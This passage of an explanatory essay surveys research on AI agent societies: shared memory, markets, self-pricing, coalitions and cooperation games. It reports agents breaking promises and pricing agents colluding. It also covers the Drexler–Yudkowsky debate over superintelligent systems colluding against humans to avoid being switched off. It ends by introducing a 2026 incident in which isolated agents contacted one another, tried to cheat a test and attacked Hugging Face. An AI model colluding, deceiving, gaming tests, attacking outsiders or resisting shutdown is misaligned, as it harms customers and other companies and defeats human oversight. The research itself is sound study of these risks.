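Two other experiments let agents decide what to leave behind. Cognizant's TerraLingua gives agents limited lifespans and scarce resources, but the artifacts they make can outlast them. The researchers report that the agents divided labour, tried to govern themselves and made artifacts that descended from earlier ones in branching lines. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (2026), three agents with no memory between turns share a store of text that gradually decays. They develop roles and keep rewriting the text, because anything they leave alone disappears.

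However, a story can be passed on and changed for a hundred generations without becoming more useful. According to the minimal experiment's report, agents reconstruct the text to fit their existing tendencies. SwarmWorld and the physics study are stronger evidence of accumulated discovery because their results were scored by something other than an agent's opinion.

### When agents build on others' work

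The successful groups worked on tasks where one agent's findings were useful to another. Agents on MoltBook have no such tasks by default, so even an excellent post helps only readers who happen to need it. But a shared problem is not enough, since several models in Eichhorn and colleagues' experiment posted nothing even though they had every function in common with their neighbours.

To benefit from the record, agents also have to read it after their peers have written something. Fable's agents usually checked the board before anyone had posted, and with eight queries per function only 4% of them read a peer's message.

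Agents can sometimes cooperate without being instructed to, and without knowing that they share a memory store. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave two agents complementary halves of a computation and access to the same store, without telling them that they shared it, and found that agents can still coordinate through such a store.

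Agents that can communicate still need someone to start the exchange. When Eichhorn and colleagues replaced the message board with an empty shared folder, no agent tried to communicate through it. When they added a note from a fictitious agent asking for data, Sol's and Astra's agents wrote messages in every run with four or eight queries per function. None of the 150 agents running the small model GPT-6 Luna replied, although 149 of them came across the note.

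*When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) distinguishes between strengthening the reasoner and changing the structure through which agents observe and report. Both made a difference in these experiments. In Liu's chains, letting GPT-6.1 Sol read the full record when it wrote its notes recovered most of the loss on the ten worst worlds, without any change to the model. But the same message board made a large difference to Argon's results and almost none to Fable's. So neither a better platform nor a better model is reliably enough on its own to make a society of agents productive.

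The difference between SwarmWorld and Silo-Bench may come from how much each agent needs from the others. In SwarmWorld, an agent can copy one nearby artifact, improve it and leave the result for the next agent. A Silo-Bench task requires combining information from many agents into one correct answer, and a single missing piece can make that answer wrong. If this explanation is right, open societies will do best at work that can advance through many small, separately useful additions.

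The successes also fit the case for using copies of one model at least as well as the case for a varied society. Eichhorn and colleagues used copies of one model in every group. SwarmWorld's agents started out identical, and each physics group ran on one model. MoltBook is the most varied of these societies, and its members built on one another's work the least. But they also had the least reason to cooperate, so MoltBook's failure is not evidence against variety.

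### Removing a discovery to see what depended on it

Citations and records of which artifacts were derived from which show that agents used earlier work, but later agents might have made the same discoveries without it. To test this, researchers could run a society on a problem with a reliable score, save its complete state at intervals, and restart it from a saved state with an important discovery erased. If the later advances then came much later or not at all, while others were unaffected, the society had built on that discovery. Erasing unimportant findings in other runs would show how much the interruption itself slows the work.

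Isolated agents and one continuing agent with the full record should get the same problem and token budget as the society. The single agent should also be able to make as many observations or run as many simulations. Otherwise a result like Argon's could be due to the amount of data rather than the exchange of ideas.

A long run would be more informative than a large population. Most of the experiments so far lasted hours or a few generations, and every run in Eichhorn and colleagues' study began from nothing. Researchers could replace all the agents many times while keeping the record, and check whether the score kept rising after isolated agents and the single agent had levelled off. If it did, that would be strong evidence for the view that intelligence grows through societies. If the single agent improved as much, the valuable part would be a good record, which one system could use as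 well as a society could.

A version of the test on a platform like MoltBook could give some members a shared problem and a reward for solving it, and leave the rest as they are. Li and colleagues' probes could then measure both groups. If the members with the shared problem began to answer one another and outperformed their best model working alone, the absence of replies in April 2026 would have been due to the platform's lack of purpose. If they answered one another and still fell short, as the agents on Silo-Bench did, the difficulty would be in reasoning together.

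## Whether trade between agents adds capability

An agent on MoltBook gains nothing by solving a stranger's problem, but in a market the stranger could pay for the solution. Payment gives agents a reason to help one another, and prices can steer each agent towards the work it does best. Trade makes human societies more productive in both ways. But a developer can replace a less able agent with a copy of a better one, which isn't possible with people.

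### Comparative advantage

Two agents can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose a strong agent can make 10 analyses or 10 programs in an hour, and a weak agent can make 1 analysis or 5 programs. If both split their time equally, they make 5.5 analyses and 7.5 programs between them.

For each analysis it makes, the strong agent gives up one program, while the weak agent gives up five. The weak agent therefore has a comparative advantage in programming, although the strong agent programs twice as fast. If the weak agent only programs and the strong agent spends 65% of its time on analyses, they make more of both:

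| Arrangement | Analyses per hour | Programs per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents split their time equally | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| The weak agent only programs | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| A second strong agent replaces the weak one | 10 | 10 |

The strong agent could then trade one analysis to the weak agent for two programs. The strong agent would end up with 5.5 analyses and 5.5 programs, compared with 5 of each when it worked alone. The weak agent would end up with 1 analysis and 3 programs, compared with 0.5 and 2.5 alone.

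If the hardware that runs the weak agent could run a second strong one, the two strong agents would make 10 analyses and 10 programs (last row of the table), far more than the strong and weak agents made by trading. The weak agent makes at most half as many programs as a strong agent would, so it is worth running only if it costs less than half as much.

Comparative advantage shows how to make good use of agents that already exist, but not that a mixed group is the best use of a computing budget. The computing power used for a weak AI agent can go toward running another copy of a stronger one, which has no equivalent among human workers. A weak agent may still be worth paying if its owner has data or tools that the strong agent can't get elsewhere.

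### Prices and scattered knowledge

In the 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek argued for markets on the grounds that the main difficulty in running an economy is making use of facts scattered among millions of people, rather than calculating the best plan from known facts. No central planner could collect all the scattered facts, but prices make it unnecessary to do so. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less tin without having to know about the mine.

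AI agents may have private knowledge, although there are only a few leading models and anyone can test them. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) argue in *MarketBench* that even when a model's design is public, nobody can fully predict whether it will complete a particular task or how many tokens it will use. An agent's owner also adds tools, instructions and data to the model, which outsiders may not be able to see.

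Fradkin and Krishnan use a simple model to show what such knowledge could be worth. Suppose a task is worth $10 to a customer. A cheap agent costs $1 per attempt and solves 50% of such tasks, an expensive one costs $4 and solves 80%, and their failures are independent. The customer nets an average of $4 per task whether they always use the cheap agent, always use the expensive one, or run both at once.

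In the market version, each agent inspects the task, knows whether it can solve it, and bids only if it can. The customer takes the cheapest bid. With v for the value of the task, p for an agent's chance of being able to solve it, c for its cost, and L and H for the cheap and expensive agents, the average gain is

p_L(v − c_L) + (1 − p_L) p_H (v − c_H) = 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 6 = $6.90

But the customer could try the cheap agent, check its work, and pay for the expensive one only if the cheap one failed. That would gain $6 on average without any bidding. The market gains 90 cents more by avoiding attempts that fail. A market therefore adds fairly little where work is easy to check, as with a program that has good tests, and it adds that only if agents can foresee their own failures.

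### How Economy of Minds works

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built an economy in which agents do not have to foresee anything. They adapted the Hayek machine, a 1990s system in which the computer scientist Eric Baum let simple programmed rules buy and sell the right to act. Here, every agent runs on the same language model, whose weights never change. The agents differ only in their written instructions, which tell each one when to act and what to do. Each agent also has a fixed bid and an account of its wealth.

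The agents start out unable to do a whole task alone. In financial research, for example, each can use only one of four tools. The economy then works as follows:

1. **Auction.** Every agent looks at the current state of the task and decides whether its instructions apply. Of those that want to act, the one with the highest bid does so.
2. **Payment.** The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted just before it. The agent that acts last collects the reward for the result.
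3. **Rent.** At intervals, every agent pays a fixed charge, so an agent that never does anything useful slowly runs out of money.
4. **Bankruptcy.** The system removes agents that run out of money.
5. **Mutation.** The language model makes new agents by slightly varying the instructions of rich agents or by trying to correct the faults of bankrupt ones.

When an agent acts, its wealth therefore changes by

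next winner's bid + any reward − its own bid

Suppose a planner bids 1, an executor bids 3 and a verifier bids 6. Each agent pays its bid to the one that acted before it, and the verifier earns 10 for a correct answer. The planner acts first, so it pays its bid to the system, and it gains 2 overall. The executor gains 3 and the verifier gains 4. If the answer is wrong, the verifier loses 6 while the other two still profit. After enough wrong answers the verifier goes bankrupt, and the executor then has nobody to pay it and starts to lose money too. Losses eventually reach the agent causing the errors, without anyone grading the individual steps.

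The system sets each new agent's bid slightly above the highest rival bid, which guarantees that the agent wins one auction and gets a trial. The bid then stays fixed. Agents that bid more than their work is worth go bankrupt, while variants of profitable agents enter with slightly higher bids. Qi and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, this pushes the highest surviving bid to within a small margin of the true value of acting. Letting the language model choose the bids worked less well.

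After training, the payments and mutations stop, and the bids only determine which agent acts next.

### Results on five tasks

| Task | Economy's average | Economy's best run | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems, with Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9% | 57.0% | 51.9% for one unrestricted agent |
| Financial research | 52.5% | 65.0% | 45.0% for one unrestricted agent |
| Scientific research | 8.5% | 20.0% | 1.8% on average and 5.0% at best for GEA |
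| Chip design (energy × delay, lower is better) | 39.3 | – | 43.1 for one unrestricted agent |
| Data transfer (cost, lower is better) | 673 | 657 | 930 for OpenEvolve |

GEA is a system whose agents improve by sharing experience, and OpenEvolve is a single coding agent that improves a program by trying many variations. The chip-design figures are averages over 24 parts of an image-recognition network.

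In mathematics, training almost tripled the average score of agents that write only about 128 tokens at a time, from 15.9% to 43.9%, but left them eight points below the unrestricted single agent. Qi and colleagues present the result as a rise to 57.0%, which would put the restricted agents ahead, but that is the score of the best run. That run may have been unusually lucky, because the best runs reached only 44% to 47% when the researchers changed the rent or the rewards. With another model, Gemma-2-9B, the economy scored 45.1% and the single agent 44.3%, a difference too small to mean much.

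In financial research, even the economy's average run beat the single agent, by 7.5 points. However, the economy had learned from 30 training tasks and the single agent had not. GEA, which also learns from experience, scored 50.0%, 2.5 points below the economy's average.

Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the financial economy one at a time. Without auctions, the average fell from 52.5% to 48.0%. It fell to 33.5% when they stopped making variants of successful agents and to 26.0% when they stopped correcting failed ones. Rewriting instructions mattered much more than the auction, and a developer can rewrite a single agent's instructions after a failure without any trade. The economy is one way to decide which instructions to keep, and an experiment would have to compare it with other ways of choosing.

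The data-transfer task gives better evidence that having many agents was not enough by itself. A group of agents that made repeated attempts without market selection reached a cost of 999, worse than OpenEvolve's 930. In chip design, the economy repeatedly settled on a layout that keeps partial sums in fast on-chip memory. Engineers already knew this layout works well, but nobody had told the agents.

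Specialists also competed successfully with a generalist. When Qi and colleagues added an agent with access to all four financial tools, its descendants multiplied briefly and then died out, leaving a single generalist. The groups specializing in company filings and web search each grew to between five and eight agents. They found that the generalist's instructions had become long and vague, while each specialist's grew more precise.

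Because all the agents share one model, the trained economy resembles the single agent with a library of skills that Xiaoxiao Li described, except that bidding determines which skill is used. Supporters of one strong system could accept the whole result as showing how to get more out of one model.

### Whether agents can price their own work

In an open market, agents from different owners would have to set their own prices. Fradkin and Krishnan tested whether six models could do this on 93 software-repair tasks. Before each attempt, the model estimated its chance of success and the number of tokens it would need.

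The models succeeded on 75.3% to 80.6% of tasks, but their average confidence ranged from 61.4% to 92.9%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's average confidence was 92.9% and GPT-5.2's was 63.2%, yet both succeeded on 80.6% of tasks. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made better forecasts than using the model's average success rate for every task. A customer would therefore learn nothing more from the other four models' forecasts than from their past results.

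The models were even worse at predicting how many tokens they would use. Gemini estimated about 1,800 tokens per task and used about 56,000. Claude Opus 4.5 estimated about 15,000 and used 36,000.

To see what such errors do to a market, Fradkin and Krishnan calculated the lowest payment at which each model would expect to break even:

bid = (token cost + penalty × (1 − p)) / p

where p is the model's estimated chance of success and the penalty for failure is $2. With a token cost of 10 cents, a model that is 93% confident would bid about 26 cents, and one that is 63% confident would bid about $1.33. In the simulation, the most a customer would pay was a random amount between nothing and $1, so the less confident model would never get that job. Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%, although they were equally good at the work. GPT-5.2 earned an average of $0.006 per task,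 when perfect foresight would have earned it $0.385.

Giving each model a summary of its past results made its forecasts of its own success more accurate, cutting the average gap between confidence and success from 10.7 to 6.2 percentage points. It did not raise profits, which went from $0.085 to $0.082 per task. The forecasts were closer to each model's overall success rate, but they still did not identify which tasks it would fail.

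Fradkin and Krishnan then ran a market in which the six models bid for 50 tasks. The market solved 29, compared with 24 for GPT-5.2 working alone in the same system. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the market used a third more tokens than GPT-5.2 alone. A second run of the market solved 23. A central router, in which one model assigned each task to a worker, solved 27, and a market whose bidders had seen their own records solved 28. Two runs of the same market differed by six tasks, so the results are too noisy to rank these methods.

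Better tools made a larger difference than any of them. GPT-5.2 alone solved 37 of the same 50 tasks when it could run tests and revise its work. With those tools, always choosing the best model for each task would have raised the total to 42, so perfect bidding could have added at most five.

These models are about a year old, and newer ones may estimate their own limits more accurately. Developers could also train models to do this, as Fradkin and Krishnan recommend. Until agents can do it reliably, customers are better off relying more on an agent's record than on its bid.

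### Whether prices pool what agents know

Hayek's argument also requires agents to learn from prices. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested this in prediction markets, where traders buy and sell a security that pays 1 if the answer to a question is yes and 0 if it is no. Traders can read its price as the probability of a yes. Three agents each received part of the information and traded in turn. Their combined information was always enough to determine the answer.

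An automated market maker raised the price as agents bought and lowered it as they sold. Under its rules, an agent that thinks only about the current round earns the most, on average, by trading until the price equals its own probability estimate. The next agent can then infer from the price what the previous one knew.

In one version, the question was whether a company's profits would exceed a target. The answer was yes only if sales were high in all three of its countries, and each agent knew about one country. Suppose sales are high everywhere:

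- The agent that trades first knows that its own country did well and gives each of the others an even chance, so it moves the price to 0.25.
- The next agent sees 0.25 and infers that the first country did well, because bad news would have sent the price to 0. Its own country did well too, so it moves the price to 0.5.
- The last agent infers from 0.5 that both other countries did well, and moves the price to 1.

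Galanis calls this version hard. In the median market, the final price implied a probability of 0.73 for the right answer. In two easier versions, that probability was almost 1.

In the hardest version, each of three agents knew whether sales were high in two of three countries, and each was missing a different country. The answer was yes only if sales were high in exactly two. If sales are high in all three, the first two agents should both trade to a price of 0.5. The last agent can then work out the answer, but only by noticing that the second agent did not move the price. If sales had been low in the country the last agent was missing, the second agent could have worked out the answer and would have moved the price to 0 or 1. The median market ended at 0.5, which is no better than guessing. People in similar experiments also seldom manage more than two steps of reasoning about what others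 know.

In April 2026, Galanis repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better in the three easier versions but not in the hardest. More markets in the hardest version ended near 0.5 and fewer were confidently wrong, which is some improvement because a price near 0.5 doesn't mislead anyone. Neither longer trading nor letting the agents post public comments helped in the main experiment. The agents usually kept their comments much shorter than their private reasoning, and a trader who reveals everything gives up the chance to profit from it.

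Any agent that saw all the facts could have answered these questions by simple counting. So when the agents have the same owner, giving every agent the facts is better than using a market. A market makes more sense when owners would not share their information without being paid.

### When smarter agents overload a shared resource

Agents also compete for things that only a few of them can use at once, such as a charging station or a wireless channel. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven agents compete for a resource with room for between one and six of them. In each round, each agent either tried to use the resource or held back, without knowing how many other agents there were. If too many tried, the resource was overloaded and those that had held back won. Otherwise, those that had tried won.

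Johnson compared a population of agents that each acted at random with more sophisticated populations. The most sophisticated agents ran on different language models, learned from their results and could form groups. They almost never overloaded the resource when it had room for well over half of them, but they overloaded it more often than the random agents did when it had room for less than about half. The crossover stayed near half in populations of 11 and 15.

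Sophisticated agents failed under scarcity because they formed groups that acted alike. Seven agents typically split into two opposing groups of three, with one agent on its own. A group of three fits easily into a resource with room for five, but overloads one with room for only two whenever its members act together. Without groups, learning agents did even worse under scarcity, because nothing limited how many could act alike.

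Part of the simple agents' advantage, however, comes from how often Johnson had them try to use the resource, not from their simplicity. Johnson matched that rate to the capacity, so when there was room for one agent, each of the seven tried a seventh of the time. By the binomial formula, two or more would then try at once in about 26% of rounds. The most sophisticated population overloaded the same resource 91.5% of the time, and its average demand stayed near three or four agents however little room there was.

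The language models were also tiny by current standards, with 124 to 410 million parameters, because Johnson wanted models that could run on a cheap device. But in related work that Johnson cites, larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did worse than small ones in the same game. So the problem does not seem to be just a lack of ability.

None of these agents could pay for a place or reserve one. A price that rose with demand would discourage agents with less urgent needs, and a booking system would make the others wait. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that current standards let an agent reach a resource, pay for it and prove its identity, but that none yet determines who gets a resource that many agents want. Economists have designed auctions that decide this among people, and designers could adapt them for agents.

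### Agents that trade for people

Two experiments at Anthropic show how agents trade when real goods are at stake. In *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each had a Claude agent with $100 to spend. Each agent interviewed its owner, then advertised, haggled and made deals with the other agents without human help. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then exchanged the goods. In a survey afterwards, 46% said they would pay for such a service.

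Anthropic also ran copies of the market in which some people had Claude Opus 4.5 and others had the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The same item sold for $3.64 more on average when Opus sold it, and the median price in the market was $12. Opus got $65 for a broken folding bicycle that Haiku sold to the same buyer for $38. People did not notice the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is perfectly fair, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices.

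Opus's skill at bargaining moved money from one person to another without making the group richer, because a higher price helps the seller only at the buyer's expense. The group gained from goods reaching people who wanted them more.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured that gain more directly. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. Each person had ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs of books, compared with 50% for guessing. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 201 participants ended up with books that scored an average of 0.55 on their own rankings, out of a possible 0.89. The agents' imprecise knowledge of what people wanted caused 85% of the shortfall.

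The agents could trade well enough but knew too little about their owners, so a longer interview might have helped more than better bargaining. Neither experiment tested whether trade lets agents solve problems they could not solve alone, because the agents exchanged things that already existed. The results matter for that question mainly because agents would need the same skills to buy work from one another.

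A market's rules can also change how much a better agent is worth. Chen, Peng and colleagues simulated a market in which one agent reported news and others traded on it. When the sponsor paid the reporter only for new evidence, people represented by Claude Sonnet earned 12.5 units more per round than people represented by Claude Haiku. When the sponsor paid for every report, the reporter repeated itself, and Sonnet's advantage shrank to 2.9 units, too little to distinguish from zero. These figures come from only six simulated worlds.

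### Comparing markets with other ways to share out work

A laboratory could give the same agents the same tasks and total budget, and change only how they divide the work. It could compare an auction, a central router, a rule that tries the cheapest agent first and moves to a more expensive one if the work fails a check, and the strongest model working alone with the whole budget. The budget would have to include the tokens that agents spend on reading tasks and preparing bids.

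The router and the second run of the market differed by 8 percentage points. Detecting a difference of that size would take about 300 tasks rather than the 50 in MarketBench.

Experimenters should also vary how much private knowledge the agents have. In one version, the router could inspect every agent's tools, data and past results. In another, each agent would keep some of these hidden from everyone else. If Hayek's argument applies to agents, the auction should do better relative to the router as more knowledge becomes private. Chen, Peng and colleagues expect markets to be most useful when information is costly, scattered and held by people who may withhold it, and least useful when cooperative contributors will share it. A company that owns all its agents is usually in the second situation. Chen, Peng and colleagues also note that their study did not compare the market with a method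 that combines agents' judgements without trade.

A fair test of Economy of Minds would compare it with a single agent that rewrites its own instructions after the same training tasks, using the same number of tokens. The average run of Qi and colleagues' economy would have to beat that agent. A second test would replace the payments with a record of which agents took part in successful attempts and keep everything else the same. This would show whether paying the previous actor adds anything.

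Grants are another alternative to prices. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a system of about ten thousand research agents that share a pool of computing credit. Lead agents write proposals, three AI judges score each one for its method, value and boldness, and the best receive funding. Proposals take little computation compared with experiments, so the judges can turn down bad ideas before they use much of it. One group of agents reported a way to train a language model to the same quality with about 30% less computation, but not all of the other groups that tested the idea agreed.

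Asaria and colleagues designed their system to allow comparison with a central planner and an unorganised group using the same amount of computation, but they have not yet made that comparison. They cite an earlier study in which 16 agents with review panels and reputations produced better and more novel findings than 16 independent agents on the same budget. Adding an auction to that study's comparison would show whether bidding or peer review is a better way to select research.

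In all these tests, the operator should be able to spend the weaker agents' share of the budget on more copies of the strongest model. If a market of different agents still did better when the strongest model had access to all the data and tools, trade would have added capability that copying could not. If the market did better only when owners kept their data and tools to themselves, its advantage would come from access to what others own, and a single system with the same access would not need the market.

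## Whether agents form alliances and keep to them

Members of a coalition have to work together for longer than two agents making a trade, and then divide what they gain. A member that can get more elsewhere may leave before the work is done, and the group then loses that member's abilities.

### When a division is stable

A coalition's value is what its members can obtain without help from outsiders. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) gives the standard definition of stability. A division of payoffs is stable if the members of every coalition together receive at least that coalition's value, so no group of agents could do better by leaving. The set of all stable divisions is called the core of the game.

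Suppose that agents A, B and C compete for a prize of 1 unit. Any two of them can seize it, one alone gets nothing, and all three together also get 1. If a, b and c are their shares, a stable division has to meet three conditions:

a + b ≥ 1,  b + c ≥ 1,  a + c ≥ 1

Adding these up counts each share twice, so the three shares must come to at least 1.5. Only 1 unit is available, so under any split some pair would do better by leaving. If A and B agree to take half each, C can offer B 0.6 and keep 0.4. A can then offer C 0.5, which leaves B with nothing and a reason to make the next offer.

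If all three agents together get 1.5, equal shares of 0.5 are stable because each pair receives 1, which is what it could get by itself. In this example, an alliance of all three can be stable only if it produces at least 1.5 times as much as any pair.

A fair division may still be unstable. The Shapley value, a common measure of fairness, gives each agent the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the agents could join. Suppose there are three interchangeable agents, and any two can earn 1 without the third. The Shapley value gives the three equal shares whether they earn 1 or 1.5 together. If they earn 1.5, each pair receives 1 and gains nothing by leaving, but if they earn 1, each pair receives only two-thirds and would do better on its own.

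Agents also have to work out which group suits them. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested this in 2,400 trials with GPT-4, Claude-3 and Llama-3, which are now old models. In its game, a coalition's value rises with the range of skills its members cover and falls with the overhead of coordinating them, and the members share it equally. In one example with three specialists, a pair is worth 0.21, or about 0.10 each, and all three together only 0.07. By the same formula, the first specialist would get 0.31 alone, so the best choice there is to form no coalition.

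Guo and colleagues counted a result as stable if no single agent preferred a different group. With a standard prompt, 41.8% of results were stable, compared with 58.4% when the agents reasoned step by step and 73.2% when they followed a procedure for comparing groups. Much of the instability came from agents that gave different answers to the same question. The test is lenient because it ignores pairs that leave together. For example, an equal three-way split of the 1-unit prize would count as stable, since an agent that leaves alone gets nothing.

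### Repetition, reputation and enforceable promises

The definition of a stable division assumes that two agents who leave together can rely on each other, but the prisoner's dilemma shows that they often can't. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which two players each get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both refuse. If only one refuses, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Refusing earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other does.

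Repetition changes this if players can respond to what happened before. Suppose that there is a chance δ of another round after each one, and that a single refusal ends cooperation for good. Cooperating is worthwhile if

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ)

which is true when δ is at least 0.5. With δ at 0.8, the game lasts five rounds on average. Lasting cooperation then brings an expected 10 points, while an agent that refuses at once can expect 3 points in the first round and 4 from the rest.

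Reputation gives the same incentive to agents that keep changing partners, if new partners can see how an agent behaved before. An enforceable promise works even in a single round. If both players agree that anyone who refuses to cooperate must pay the other 2 points, cooperating earns 2 points and refusing earns 1, whatever the other player does. In the contest for 1 unit, a binding contract between A and B would stop C from luring B away, but C would still get nothing.

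Tewolde and colleagues tested these arrangements on six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games. They also tested a mediator, a third party that plays for any agent that lets it, following rules that everyone knows beforehand. The agents themselves proposed and then voted on the contracts and the mediators' rules. In the table, 0% means that every player refused to cooperate and 100% that all cooperated. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that score best.

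| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain from cooperation | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| Single game, no arrangement | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32% | – |
| Reputation, with records of earlier partners too | 23% | – |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, the fuller form of reputation, mediation and contracts can all sustain full cooperation between selfish players, although it remains possible that every player refuses to cooperate. The differences in the table therefore reflect how well the models used each arrangement. They were worst at using reputations, and even cooperated less with an agent that had cooperated in the previous round than with a newcomer with no record.

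The group earned the most under contracts, but the agents' shares were uneven. The version of Gemini that did not reason before answering earned 114% of what it would have received under full cooperation, while the older GPT-4o earned 45%. An agent can score above 100% by collecting payments from others or taking advantage of their cooperation.

The researchers told every model to maximise its own points, so the low scores without an arrangement do not show how the models would treat one another under friendlier instructions. The software also enforced the contracts by moving the points automatically, whereas agents from different companies would need a payment system or a court to enforce theirs.

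Agents are much less likely to keep promises that nothing enforces. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put nine models into single-round games in which every player first announced a move and then chose one in private. On average, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios, usually without mentioning in their reasoning that they were doing so. Some of these broken promises harmed nobody. For example, if two players promise to do a job that needs only one, one of them can safely drop out.

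However, the researchers assigned the promises, and a model may be less likely to keep a promise it did not choose. Shi and colleagues expect models to break promises they write themselves too, but a model that writes its own promises can limit them to what it plans to do.

### Diplomacy and bargaining

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for a majority of 34 supply centres on a map of Europe (*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, 2025). They negotiate in private and form shifting alliances, but nothing they say binds their later moves. Because one player's gain is another's loss, the game resembles the contest for 1 unit more than the one for 1.5, and alliances that include everyone cannot last.

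*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tested general-purpose models by having each play France in 20 matches against the same opponents. Larger models generally scored higher, although between 6% and 14% of orders contained errors. The other players sent much warmer messages to one of the two best models, o3 and Kimi-K2, than to the other. A model could evidently score well with different kinds of relationships, whether through loyalty or a well-timed betrayal.

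In *Age of LLM* (2026), 15 more recent models fought two-player wars in which they could message each other. Near the end, 28% of the losing players' messages made threats that the sender could not carry out. Players announced that they were building missile silos 14% of the time, compared with 41% for tanks. They may have been hiding the silos, or they may have forgotten to mention them. A two-player war has no third player to ally with, but the results give agents a reason to doubt what a potential ally tells them.

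A record of past behaviour can help agents decide whom to believe. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) describes negotiations among several agents, one of which may secretly be working against the rest. After each game, the agents rate one another, and the ratings carry over into the next. As the title suggests, identifying the untrustworthy agent is not enough to produce a good agreement. The reputation results in *CoopEval* are similar, since those models also had information about their partners and used it badly.

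Agents have been able to form alliances with people for several years. In 2022, Meta introduced Cicero, which negotiated in ordinary language in the full game of Diplomacy, and Diplodocus, which played a version without messages. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes an expert player who found one of Diplodocus's openings for Germany "uncomfortably committal" because it depended so heavily on one alliance. The expert would not play it in full, despite its very good results. A program can therefore build an alliance through its moves alone, but both systems were designed only for Diplomacy.

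### Agents that set prices

Sellers can also form a coalition without exchanging messages. If each keeps its price high but cuts it whenever a rival does, all of them earn more at the buyers' expense. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes work by Fish and colleagues on whether language models reach such prices without being told to collude.

Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, compared nine models in markets with two and three sellers. The models differed in how far they colluded, but at least one kept prices above the competitive level in both kinds of market. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which firms run by language models with lasting memory of past rounds divided up a market for several products without sending each other messages.

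Many such studies use identical or nearly identical agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that collusion is harder to sustain when some agents are less patient than others. The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows why. An agent that values each round at 80% of the one before gets 10 points from cooperating and 7 from refusing immediately. If it values each round at only 40%, it gets 3.33 points from cooperating and 3.67 from refusing immediately. One impatient seller may therefore undercut the others and end the arrangement for everyone.

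These experiments are fairly good evidence that agents can sustain a simple alliance when they meet repeatedly and can see what the others did. But keeping a price high takes much less coordination than running a joint research project.

### Drexler's argument that different AIs need not collude

If differences between agents undermine collusion, developers could use them deliberately. Drexler argued this in the 2019 work that proposed AI services, and repeated the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. Many people assume that highly capable AIs would inevitably unite against humans. Drexler answers that collusion depends on conditions that developers can choose:

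| | Collusion is easier | Collusion is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect of a defector | The scheme survives | The scheme fails |
| Similarity | Shared histories and aims | Different histories, opposed aims |
| Communication | Any pair can talk | Only a few limited channels |
| Decisions | Repeated and visible | Made once and hard to observe |
| Knowledge | Everyone knows the situation | Each system knows little beyond its task |

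In Drexler's design, some AI systems compete to propose plans and others compete to find faults in them. People then choose a plan, and specialised agents carry it out in small steps while other systems monitor them. Each system that answers questions treats every question separately, so it cannot reward or punish another system later. This removes the repeated interaction that sustained cooperation in the games. People could then get useful answers, including about AI safety, from systems they do not trust individually.

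Yudkowsky replies that twenty systems far more intelligent than people would look for a way to cooperate if they could all gain from it. They might not need to meet repeatedly, because each could predict how the others reason, then cooperate with those likely to cooperate in return. They would not need the same aims either, since two systems that want different things can both prefer getting half of the world's resources to being switched off. Yudkowsky accepts that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but doubts that people could use them to prevent disaster before stronger ones appeared.

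Other critics point out that copies of a model may act alike without communicating, and that communication between models working on the internet is hard to limit. Drexler would treat several copies as a single source of information, so their agreement would not count as confirmation. He also stresses that he claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, which examples of failed arrangements do not disprove.

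Drexler's logic is right, but a developer would still have to show that a particular arrangement works. Using models from different companies may not provide enough variety, because such models often make the same mistakes. Adding more agents helps only if a single defector can ruin a plot. If a plot needs only ten participants, they are easier to find among a thousand agents than among twenty.

Nobody can yet test the disagreement on systems as capable as those Yudkowsky has in mind. Collusion among present systems depends strongly on the kinds of conditions Drexler lists, which supports his argument as it applies to AI at roughly today's level.

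### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated contacted one another, tried to cheat a test and attacked an outside company, Hugging Face. Nobody had planned the group or assigned its roles, so the incident shows how agents organise when left to themselves. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the findings of three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, who spent six days at OpenAI.

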